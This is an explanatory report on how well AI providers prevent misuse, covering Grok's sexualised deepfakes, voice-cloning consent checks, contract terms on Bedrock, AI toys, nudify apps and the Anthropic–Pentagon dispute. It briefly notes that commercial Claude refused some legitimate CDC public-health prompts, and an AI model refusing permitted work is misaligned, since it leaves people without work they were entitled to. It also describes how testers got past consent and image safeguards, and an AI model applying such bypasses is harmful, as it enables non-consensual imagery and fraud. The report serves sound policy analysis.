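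The two studies counted different things, so their figures do not show that abuse fell from 65 percent to 3 percent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted any realistic picture of a person in swimwear, whatever the user had asked for. The Delft researchers counted only explicit requests for intimate imagery of a real person that Grok carried out. They have no comparable data from before the January restrictions, and X had turned down their request for official access to its data in late 2025. Their 3 percent figure is also not a bypass rate, because they started from conversations in which Grok had produced an image and so left out requests it refused.

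The study shows that the block was still failing regularly. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks and exceeded 6 percent of conversations on the worst day. About 81 percent of the people targeted appeared to be women. The study classed 23 percent as private individuals, but that figure is very rough because its model identified a person's public role correctly only 52 percent of the time. Fewer than half of the requests involved removing clothing or increasing nudity, so a filter that looked only for nudity would have missed many of them.

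According to the ruling of the District Court of Amsterdam (2026), lawyers for xAI and X wrote to the Dutch organisation Offlimits on 6 March to defend Grok's then-current image functions. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexualised video, and it gave screenshots to the court where it was suing the companies. Even one such video is strong evidence against the companies' claim that they had made this output impossible. The court ordered them to stop offering the undressing function.

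In April, NBC News reported finding dozens of Grok-generated sexualised images and videos of real women posted on X over the past month. None of the women were naked, and none appeared to be minors. NBC thought the number of such posts had fallen considerably since January, and it saw many public requests that Grok refused or did not answer. Most of the posts disappeared after NBC sent its findings to xAI.

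In June, more explicit material turned up on Grok's own website. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) describes a review of hundreds of public links to images and videos made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Dozens led to sexualised content, including full nudity and sex acts. Some of it was photorealistic, and the people shown included celebrities and a member of the US Congress. The files had no dates, so some may have been made before the January restrictions, although users had shared some of the links on X only days earlier. WIRED could see only files that users had made public, and files are not public by default. The companies took this material down, too, after a journalist asked about it.

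The companies twice removed material that reporters had found through an ordinary search or public links. Henry Ajder, who has tracked explicit deepfakes for almost a decade, told WIRED that Grok's safeguards still fell short of those on other mainstream tools.

### Did users evade the safeguards?

Musk and his companies have repeatedly blamed users. In January, Musk attributed the problem to "user requests" and to "adversarial hacking" that sometimes made Grok do something unexpected. At the Dutch hearing in March, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and that the court should not penalise it for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). In April, X said that it strictly prohibited non-consensual explicit deepfakes and listed safeguards including prompt filters, frequent model updates and real-time analysis of evasion attempts.

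This explanation doesn't fit the evidence on the flood itself. AI Forensics found that Grok complied with simple, direct requests, so users didn't need to get around anything. In the Reuters test, the reporters disguised nothing, and many volunteered facts that should have led to a refusal, yet more than three in four of their requests succeeded across the two rounds. The reporters also weren't the malicious users xAI described, since they had photographed themselves. When Reuters asked for comment, xAI repeatedly sent an automatic reply that accused "Legacy Media" of lying.

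The explanation fits the public account better from February onwards. NBC found that many users had changed their tactics after Grok began to refuse the obvious requests. X was then dealing with people who looked for gaps, as every provider must. But the 9 March video came from a direct request, and the material WIRED found was on xAI's own website.

xAI is right that no provider can stop all abuse. The more useful comparison is with what its competitors stopped in the same weeks, using the same requests. Oregon and Virginia allege in lawsuits filed in November 2026 that the weaker safeguards were a deliberate way to attract users, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. The tests cannot establish the motive. They do show that X cut the share of revealing pictures on its public account from about half to under a tenth within two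 weeks, once it decided to block them.

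## What stops someone from cloning another person's voice?

A recording of a voice doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to its use. Unlike an image editor, though, a voice-cloning service can check consent by asking the speaker to say something new, which someone who has only found a clip online can't easily supply. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six popular voice-cloning products for a report in March 2025, and four of them had no such check.

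### From a short recording to a clone

A voice-cloning model trains on recordings of a very large number of speakers and learns to separate what people say from how they sound, including pitch, tone and rhythm. When a user uploads a sample, the software reduces it to a list of numbers that describes the voice. It then uses those numbers to generate speech in that voice from any text the user types. Nobody has to retrain the model for each new voice, so the sample can be short. Speechify, one of the six products, accepts clips of 5 to 60 seconds, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) cites an estimate from McAfee, a security company, that about three seconds of audio is enough.

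Other tools change a person's voice as they talk. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire wrote to four voice companies on behalf of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She cited research by the cybersecurity firm NCC Group, which found that people with limited skills and money could already get what they needed to clone a voice in real time. A scammer who does this can hold a conversation, and the provider has no typed text to screen.

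### What each consent check establishes

A checkbox confirming consent is the weakest check because the service doesn't verify the user's answer. It may remind a podcast producer to ask a guest for permission, but it won't stop anyone already planning a fraud.

A stronger safeguard is to require the user to submit a recording of a set consent statement, which software transcribes to check the words. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, a June 2024 investigation, found this check at two companies, Descript and Veed. The check blocks people who have only clips from social media, since the speaker is unlikely to have said that text in public. But transcription doesn't identify the speaker, and Proof News got past the check at both companies.

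The strongest consent check compares a live reading with the uploaded voice sample. The service shows text that the user could not have predicted and allows only a short time to read it aloud. The reading passes only if the words are correct and the voice matches the sample.

A strict live check also blocks some of the people who need cloning most. Someone who can no longer speak may want to recreate their voice from old recordings, but can't read anything aloud for the check. A provider could handle such requests by hand. Consumer Reports suggested that companies consider supervising voice cloning in general instead of offering it as a self-service product, though that would be slow and expensive for a service with millions of users.

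### How speaker matching works

Speaker-matching software turns each of two recordings into a list of numbers, much as a cloning model does, and calculates how similar the lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the software treats the voices as the same.

A speaker verification system's false acceptance rate is the share of impostors it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of genuine speakers it rejects. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The table uses invented rates for a service that receives 10,000 cloning requests, 100 of them from impostors.

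| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Impostors accepted | Genuine speakers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 5 | 99 |
| High | 1% | 5% | 1 | 495 |

With the high threshold, the service stops four more impostors and turns away 396 more genuine customers. It could turn away fewer genuine customers by allowing a second try. If the tries are independent, only about 25 genuine customers will fail twice, while the expected number of impostors who get through rises from one to two. In practice, the tries may not be independent, because someone with a heavy cold may fail every time.

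The false acceptance rate also depends on who the impostors are. A company may measure it with people who don't sound much like the target, but a voice clone is built to sound like the target. The Joint Economic Committee's letters cite reports from the BBC and Vice in which cloned voices passed the voice checks that banks use to identify customers. A low rate against human impostors is therefore weak evidence that the check will reject cloned voices, and a provider needs a separate test of whether a live person is talking.

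### Protected voices and traced audio

Some services also keep a list of voices that nobody may clone. ElevenLabs, a large voice company, calls these "no-go voices". Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that the list covers hundreds of public figures. The block doesn't depend on what the user claims about consent, so it protects those people much more firmly than a consent checkbox does. It doesn't protect people who aren't on the list, such as a grandson whose voice a scammer wants to clone.

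Longer lists also produce more false matches, because the software compares each new sample with every voice on the list. Suppose the list has 500 protected voices, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in 1,000 comparisons. If the errors are independent, an ordinary customer has a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of matching at least one protected voice. To reduce this to 1 percent, the provider would need an error rate of about one in 50,000. That would require a stricter matching threshold, which would miss more clones of the people on the list.

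The protection offered by a list of blocked voices depends heavily on who is on it. In tests for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), ElevenLabs was the only tool that recognised and blocked the voices of American and British politicians, but it did not block major politicians from the European Union. Speechify and PlayHT each produced a convincing clone in all 40 of their test runs. If the runs were independent, each tool's true failure rate was very likely above 90 percent.

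Tracing works only after someone has generated the audio. An investigator has to identify the service that made the clip, the service has to find the account, and the account has to lead to a real person. ElevenLabs said in 2025 that it was adding signed C2PA records, which OpenAI also attaches to images, to its audio files. These records help with a file posted online, but a telephone call transmits only the sound, so a watermark within the sound is more likely to survive it.

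### The March 2025 test

Consumer Reports announced the test results in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Justin Brookman (2025), its director of technology policy, later described the method to a Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. The researchers tried to clone one Consumer Reports employee's voice with each product, using publicly available audio. The table combines Brookman's account with those of NBC Miami and IT Brew.

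| Product | Consent check | Result | Price of a custom clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar | Cloned | $5 |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar | Cloned | Free |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar | Cloned | Free |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar | Cloned | Free |
| Resemble AI | Recording made in real time | Check bypassed, but the clone was not "compelling" | $1 |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Not cloned from public audio alone, but testers noted a way round the check | Free |

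News reports differ on whether four or five of the products failed because they treat Resemble AI differently. The researchers got past its check, so NBC Miami counted it among five products with safeguards that were easy to bypass. Brookman counted four because the researchers could not easily make a good clone with Resemble AI. For a victim's family, the quality of the clone matters more than whether someone bypassed the check. But one poor clone of one voice doesn't establish that the check reliably prevents good ones. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards" against deepfakes and impersonation.

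Consumer Reports chose the six companies to represent a range of practices, so four out of six is not an estimate for the whole industry. The test also used only one voice, so it can't provide a bypass rate for the two stronger checks. The small sample hardly matters for the other four products, because ticking a box works the same way for every user.

The researchers also checked what customers had to reveal about themselves. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name, an email address or both. ElevenLabs and Resemble AI charged for a custom clone, so they had a payment to trace. Descript had one of the better consent checks despite collecting so little information, while the researchers encountered no consent check at ElevenLabs. Consumer Reports recommended requiring both a unique script for the speaker to read and a credit card on file, though a stolen card would make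 the customer harder to trace.

ElevenLabs replied that it already screened customers, blocked no-go voices and used a "voice CAPTCHA", which requires the user to speak. The researchers met no technical check on consent, so the voice CAPTCHA evidently did not apply to the kind of clone they made. In April 2026, the company told Axios that its safeguards included blocking clones of celebrities and public figures and using automated and human reviews to find violations. In the part of its statement that Axios published, it did not mention a consent check for private individuals.

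In a letter to ElevenLabs, Hassan asked for figures that would show how well such measures work: how many attempts to clone a no-go voice the company had detected, how many it had stopped in progress, and its estimated success rate. She also asked whether it required live recordings and how it kept banned users from coming back. Lovo, Speechify and Veed, which received similar letters, did not immediately respond to Axios.

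### The complaint against Speechify

The closest thing to a retest came in July 2026 and covered only Speechify. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, worked with law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who opened accounts and tried the company's free and paid products. The group said it had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, which it summarized in a press release (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). No regulator's finding supports the allegations yet.

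The complaint describes two hurdles that don't appear in accounts of the 2025 test. Speechify Studio, the version for creators, now prompts the user to read a script, and its free plan no longer includes voice cloning. The cheapest plan with cloning is advertised at $19 a month, but the complaint says the company charges for a full year at once, which would be $228.

According to the complaint, the script adds no protection because Speechify's software did not check whether the recording matched it. To finish, the user ticked a box and typed a name. If this is accurate, Speechify asked for a recorded consent statement but left out the check that makes one useful. The complaint calls the script a "false safeguard" and a deceptive practice because people who see the prompt will assume the company verifies the recording.

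The students tested the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed theirs. They also typed in messages based on known scams, including a demand for unpaid tax and a grandchild's plea for bail money. Speechify generated every message. It also produced the message from the 2024 Biden robocall in a clone of Biden's voice, more than two years after that call became the best-known example of this kind of abuse.

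Speechify's terms prohibit deceptive voice clones made without the speaker's explicit consent, but they also state that the company does not systematically review what users submit. The company promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator" on its blog and suggested pranks as one use. The complaint reports no sign that Obama had agreed to it.

The complaint does not give the number of attempts or say how many failed, and its purpose is to get regulators to act against the company. It also doesn't report whether Speechify later closed the test accounts, so the test is better evidence about the checks before generation than about enforcement afterwards. But the main findings agree with the Consumer Reports test and with the 40 failures in 2024. The complaint cites Speechify's failure to answer Consumer Reports' questions in 2025 as evidence that the company knew about the problem. Silence alone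 doesn't prove that, but the company probably knew, because a widely reported test had named it.

A filter for scam phrases could have caught some of the students' messages. Consumer Reports recommends such filters, which it calls semantic guardrails, but they would also block some legitimate work, such as a bank's training video about fraud or a radio play with a kidnapping in it. A provider could hold these requests for review, but scams can also use sentences that seem harmless, and the software can't determine who will receive the call.

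### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received an automated call in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the calls. He had paid a magician to make the audio, and the magician used ElevenLabs.

The voice service had the first chance to stop the calls. ElevenLabs' policies prohibit fraud and cloning without consent, according to the Joint Economic Committee's letters, but no control blocked a clone of the sitting president that January. Biden was not there to read a text aloud, so requiring a live reading that matched the voice sample would have stopped the clone, unless the magician had found a way past the check. A list of protected voices that included Biden's could also have stopped it. ElevenLabs was blocking American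 politicians' voices when the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested it a few months later.

Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, analysed the recording and concluded that it was made with ElevenLabs' technology. ElevenLabs traced the audio to an account and suspended it, according to a person familiar with the matter whom Fortune (2024) quoted on 27 January, four days after the primary. The suspension may have prevented further clones from that account, but the calls had already been made.

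The telephone company had the second chance to stop the calls. American carriers attach a digital rating to calls that shows how confident they are that the caller may use the displayed number. Lingo Telecom, which put these calls on the network, gave them the highest rating, although the number belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who had nothing to do with them. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, found that Lingo had not properly checked whether its customer had the right to use the number. In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to verify its customers more strictly.

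A lower rating would not necessarily have stopped the calls, because the rating only labels a call and carriers still deliver many calls with low ratings. To stop them, Lingo would have had to refuse the calls until its customer proved it had the right to use the number. That would have worked whichever voice service Kramer's magician had used, and even if a human impressionist had recorded the message. If only ElevenLabs had blocked the magician, he might have switched to a competitor or to a model he could download and run himself.

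Much later, the Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for the calls under a law against faking caller ID with harmful intent. It had already declared in February 2024 that existing restrictions on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. The largest penalty in the case was therefore for faking the phone number, and the acquittal suggests that criminal law is an uncertain deterrent to voice cloning.

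### Measured losses and estimates

Scammers have used cloned voices, but nobody has a good count of how often. According to Axios, the FBI counted $893 million in reported losses to AI-related scams in 2025, a total that includes fake pictures, documents and written messages as well as voices. *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*, from Senator Kelly's office, cites FBI figures showing that older people lost nearly $8 billion to scams of all kinds that year, including more than $350 million, or roughly 4 to 5 percent, to scams known to involve AI.

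The real share could be higher or lower. Many victims never report a scam, and those who do may not know that software produced the voice. Others may blame AI when the caller was a good mimic or when they panicked and mistook the voice. The grandparent scam, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, is older than voice cloning.

People reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 total, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The Consumer Federation of America cites this figure in the case against Speechify. But it covers every kind of impersonation, with or without AI, so we can't tell from it how much of the increase came from cloned voices, let alone from one company's product.

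Politicians and security companies often quote a much larger number. Deloitte, a consulting firm, predicted in 2024 that generative AI could help push yearly American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to as much as $40 billion in 2027. The 2023 figure alone is nearly 14 times the FBI's 2025 figure for AI-related scams, so the two don't measure the same thing. Deloitte's number is a forecast for many kinds of fraud, not a measurement of voice cloning.

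Surveys can also exaggerate how common these scams are, because many people can know the same victim. McAfee asked 7,000 people in 2023 about AI voice-cloning scams, and 25 percent said they had experienced one or knew someone who had, IT Brew reported. If 1 percent of people were victims and each person knew 25 others well enough to hear about a scam, about 23 percent would say yes.

Individual cases show the harm more clearly than the totals, though AI's role in them is sometimes uncertain too. In 2025, a court sentenced a New York man to prison for his part in a scheme that took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The victims say the callers used AI to imitate their relatives' voices. Consumer Reports collected similar stories from its members. One member in New York was sure the caller was a grandson in trouble, went to the bank for $5,000, and did not believe the teller's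 warning that it was a scam. The letters to the voice companies also describe much larger thefts from businesses, including $35 million that a bank manager in Hong Kong transferred in 2020 after hearing a cloned voice. That theft happened well before the cheap services in the 2025 test became popular, so criminals with enough money had other ways to get a clone.

Many AI-assisted scams don't involve a cloned voice. The Joint Economic Committee's letters describe callers who use artificial voices to pose as bank employees, officials or romantic partners. An invented voice is enough for this, and ElevenLabs alone offers thousands of ready-made ones. Even a perfect consent check wouldn't stop these scams, because there is no real speaker to ask for permission.

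## Do contract terms bind the businesses that build on a model?

A flow-down clause prevents abuse only if someone notices a violation and is willing to act on it. A cloud company often hosts the model for both the provider and the deployer, so three companies may share the work of detecting violations and responding to them.

### From the provider to the app's user

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers models from many providers through a service called Bedrock. A start-up that uses Bedrock to build a companion app on Anthropic's Claude accepts Anthropic's contract by using the model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces the providers' contracts. The version dated August 2025 allows the start-up and its users to use Claude only in compliance with Anthropic's usage policy. The app's users never sign Anthropic's contract, so the start-up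 has to impose the rules through its own terms of service.

AWS's own policy forbids customers to use its AI services to depict a person's voice or likeness without consent, or to "facilitate or allow others" to do so. A deployer that offers face editing on Bedrock is therefore bound by this rule, whatever the model's provider requires.

The table follows the start-up's promises upwards, using Claude Fable 5 as the model.

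| Party | Whose promise it holds | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | The app's users | User accounts and any conversations it stores | Close a user's account |
| AWS | The start-up | Prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Suspend one model or all of Bedrock |
| Anthropic | The start-up | Not the conversations AWS stores | Suspend access, end the contract, pass on legal claims |

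Anthropic's fastest remedy is suspension, which requires only a reasonable belief that the start-up or any of its users is breaking the policy. Ending the contract for a breach takes 30 days' notice and gives the start-up a chance to fix the problem.

Financial liability is a weaker threat. If the start-up paid Anthropic $2,000 in the past year, Anthropic could recover at most $2,000 for an ordinary breach and nothing for damage to its reputation. The limit does not apply if a third party sues Anthropic because the start-up's users violated the usage policy. The start-up would then have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, though a small company may not have the money.

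Cohere, a Canadian provider, is more explicit about the deployer's duties. Its Bedrock contract treats any breach by a user as a breach by the deployer. The deployer must report the breach immediately and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include blocking that user. Cohere can therefore have one user blocked without suspending the deployer, which would also cut off every innocent user of the app.

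The person harmed by the abuse is usually not a party to any of these contracts. Twelve Labs' Bedrock contract for its video-analysis models gives outsiders no rights except under its indemnity terms. A woman whose face appears in a prohibited image would have to rely on other law or persuade one of the companies to act.

### Who can see a violation

For most models on Bedrock, nobody above the deployer routinely keeps the conversations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS may scan for violations automatically but stores content only in limited cases. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only flagged traffic. For other models, the only content it says it may store is suspected child sexual abuse material, which it may also block and report; this does not include sexual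 images of adults made without their consent.

The model's provider sees even less. AWS does not share the stored conversations with providers. Under their contracts, Cohere and Twelve Labs have no access to what customers submit through Bedrock, although Cohere receives figures on the volume of use. An earlier version of Anthropic's Bedrock terms provided for a notice when someone submitted harmful content, but not for sharing the content itself. A provider in this position depends on the cloud company, the deployer or an outside complaint to learn about a violation.

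Whether a cloud provider shares customers' prompts and answers with a model's developer is a commercial choice. Google Cloud requires customers who want Claude Fable 5 to let it share theirs with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while AWS offers the same model without sharing them.

Large customers often get more privacy. Google Cloud, for example, exempts customers with master agreements from prompt logging. Google may still log their use of a version of its Gemini 4 Argon that is more permissive about computer security, but the logs stay in the customer's own environment and Google's staff have no right to read them. A bank may have good reasons to insist on this, but it gives the provider less oversight of some of the deployers with the most users.

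Even a cloud company that reads a forbidden prompt may know only which deployer's account it came from, and need the deployer to connect it to a person. When AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the deployer's account and asks for information, so it relies largely on deployers to report on themselves. It may suspend a deployer that doesn't reply.

Contracts can also prevent outsiders from checking how easily a model can be misused. Twelve Labs forbids customers to run security or vulnerability tests on its service, so a deployer would need permission to test how easily its own users could misuse the model.

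### Prohibitions and technical requirements

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined the licences that developers attach to models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. Nearly all the use restrictions it analysed simply prohibited a use. The most common licences with such restrictions, called Responsible AI Licences, were especially popular for image generators because Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, was released under one.

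A licence can instead require a technical measure, such as a filter on the output of any image generator offered to the public. Such a clause is much easier to check than a rule against deceptive pictures, because an auditor can send 100 forbidden prompts to the deployer's app and see whether anything blocks them, while a breach of the rule may depend on what a user intended. Someone still has to do the audit, and the clause has to specify how well the filter must work, because a deployer could satisfy a bare requirement to "have a filter" with a list of ten banned words.

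AWS leaves much of this to the businesses that deploy models through Bedrock. It says on its security blog that customers "can" add their own safety checks on prompts, so those checks are optional.

Google Cloud can enforce its data-sharing condition for Claude Fable 5 directly because it controls access to the model. A deployer that refuses to share its data doesn't get the model, so nobody has to discover a breach afterwards. The condition guarantees only that Anthropic can look for abuse, but a promise from the deployer would achieve less.

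Standard contracts have the advantage of being easier for the provider to change than negotiated ones. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* points out that providers like to keep lists of forbidden uses in separate policies, which they can change alone, while changing a contract requires both sides to agree. On Bedrock, however, Anthropic can also amend the contract itself by posting a new version, which takes effect 30 days later. A provider could therefore require filters quickly, at least for customers on standard terms.

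### Why a deployer might comply

Deployers know their users and what their product is for, which is the best argument for relying on them. A tutoring app can reject anything unrelated to schoolwork, which a general chatbot can't do, and a bank already knows its customers' names. A deployer that has built its whole product on one model also has a lot to lose if the provider cuts it off, and on Bedrock it could lose access to every other model too.

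The threat of suspension matters more when a company is likely to be caught and switching providers would be expensive. In a hypothetical case, an app earns $50,000 a month, and a good filter would cost $10,000 a month in computing and lost customers. If a suspension would cost the company a year's revenue ($600,000), the filter pays for itself once it lowers the monthly chance of suspension by 1.7 percentage points. If the company could move to another provider within a week, a suspension would cost only about $11,500, and the filter would have to lower that chance by 87 percentage points. If nobody is looking for violations, the chance of suspension is close to zero with or without a filter.

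The provider's incentives are mixed too. It loses a paying customer whenever it ends a contract, and TechTarget notes that monitoring takes staff and resources that a provider may lack. A deployer that makes its money from the forbidden use is the least likely to comply, because a working filter would destroy its business.

### Signing up as a toy maker

In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma, an AI teddy bear running on an OpenAI model, had told its researchers how to find and light matches and had talked in depth about sex. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI then suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy of Singapore, for violating its policies. The suspension followed an outside group's test, so any monitoring by OpenAI had apparently not been enough.

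PIRG later tested what a toy company must do to access a model. Its researchers signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions and required little more than an email address and a credit card number, as Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers would use the model or whether the product was for minors.

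The researchers then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes on each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so Anthropic's sign-up question did not by itself prevent the build. Such a question works only if the person signing up answers honestly and someone acts on the answer.

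The companies' rules differed as much as their checks. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys advertised as running on Gemini. If the advertisements are true, Google isn't enforcing its rule. OpenAI allows its models in children's toys and holds the toy makers responsible for keeping minors safe, although it bars children under 13 from its own chatbot. A toy maker that uses OpenAI's models may therefore not break any rule until the toy produces something forbidden.

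OpenAI replied that its rules for protecting minors apply to every developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm. PIRG tested access and set-up, not these classifiers, so its result doesn't measure how often they would catch a dangerous toy in use. PIRG also made only one set of applications, which matters little where the sign-up form asks everyone for the same few details.

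Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI's ban on FoloToy worked, and a parent who reads FoloToy's advertising has no way to find out. FoloToy still advertised access to GPT-5.1 after its suspension, while OpenAI told PIRG that the access remained revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy could be lying, using an account opened under another name, or using one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

### "Nudify" apps in the app stores

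Apple and Google also set rules for the developers whose apps they distribute through their app stores, and they can try an app before they list it. This puts them in a much better position than a model provider that never sees the finished product.

Google and Apple had already banned "nudify" apps, which edit photographs of clothed people to make them look naked or nearly naked, but still missed dozens of them in their stores. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an investigative group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make non-consensual sexualised pictures of women, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). The two counts overlap because some developers offered an app in both stores.

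Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reports that people had downloaded the apps more than 700 million times and that the apps had earned over $117 million. The download total includes people who used the apps for something harmless, so it doesn't measure abuse. One of the apps, DreamFace, was rated for ages 9 and up in Apple's store. According to Android Authority, the stores take a cut of up to 30 percent, which would be as much as $35 million if it applied to all the revenue. Apple and Google were therefore earning money from apps that broke the ban they had to enforce.

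The stores removed many of the apps after the report. If they could identify the violations within days, they could probably have found them earlier with the same kind of search. But the April edition of Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) found that both stores were still approving some nudify apps and sometimes led users to them through search suggestions and advertisements. Nearly 40 percent of the top results for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" could make altered pictures of women, according to Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (2026).

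The apps in the April report had 483 million downloads, according to Ticong's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads* (2026). The two investigations covered different sets of apps, so the lower number is not evidence of a decline. In May, a coalition of 55 American civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that joined the coalition.

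### Licence terms that disappear

A provider that publishes its model's parameters can't suspend anyone, so it has to rely on licence terms passed along with the files. Suppose a developer releases a model under a licence that forbids sexual images of real people and requires anyone who passes the model on to keep that rule. Someone adapts the model and uploads the new version under the MIT licence, a short open-source licence with no limits on use. A third person builds an app, reads only the MIT licence, and never learns about the rule, even though the original terms may still apply.

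Developers often drop a model's restrictive licence terms when they build it into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. It found that developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5 percent of the cases where a model went into an application. These terms include conditions on matters such as credit and commercial use, so the figure does not measure how many bans on abuse were dropped.

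The same thing happens when developers adapt one another's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to become more permissive from a model to its descendants. The earliest licences in these family trees were mostly restrictive, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama.

Much of this may be carelessness, which software could reduce. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that compares almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4 percent of the licence conflicts in applications. It would help developers who want to comply, but it would not stop someone from deliberately removing a rule or address models that never had one. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found Responsible AI Licences on 12.1 percent of the models on Hugging Face and open-source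 licences on 61.5 percent.

### The Pentagon rejects two restrictions

The provider is usually the stronger party to these contracts. In 2026, Anthropic faced a customer much stronger than itself, the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War.

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed some things that Anthropic forbids ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could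 not see the scores and the scoring system could not block anything.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from another government customer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The refusals were a technical control and operated regardless of what the contract said. Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for public health work.

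In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

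Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, while Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, but it gave evidence in court that the potential cancellations came to hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. TechTarget reports that the Pentagon has since turned to more accommodating providers such as OpenAI.

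The dispute supports both sides of the argument about contracts. If an unmonitored promise were worthless, the Pentagon could have signed it and ignored it. Its choice to fight publicly instead suggests that a large organisation with its own lawyers takes such a clause seriously. But Anthropic's only real remedy was to stop supplying the model, and the Pentagon could replace the model and make the refusal very expensive for Anthropic.

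Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

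That reasoning makes it harder for any provider to back its terms with a technical control. Anthropic has to trust the customer if it relies on the contract alone, but a government customer may treat a limit built into the model as a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

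## Does checking customers' identities prevent misuse?

A provider can suspend or sue a customer only if it can find them. If an account requires nothing but an email address, someone who loses it can open another the same day. Know-your-customer checks are meant to apply penalties to the person instead of the account. No published study appears to measure whether such checks reduce the misuse of AI models. Most of the evidence comes from cases where people got access under false names or through someone else's account, so it shows more about how checks fail than about how much misuse they prevent.

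### What each check proves

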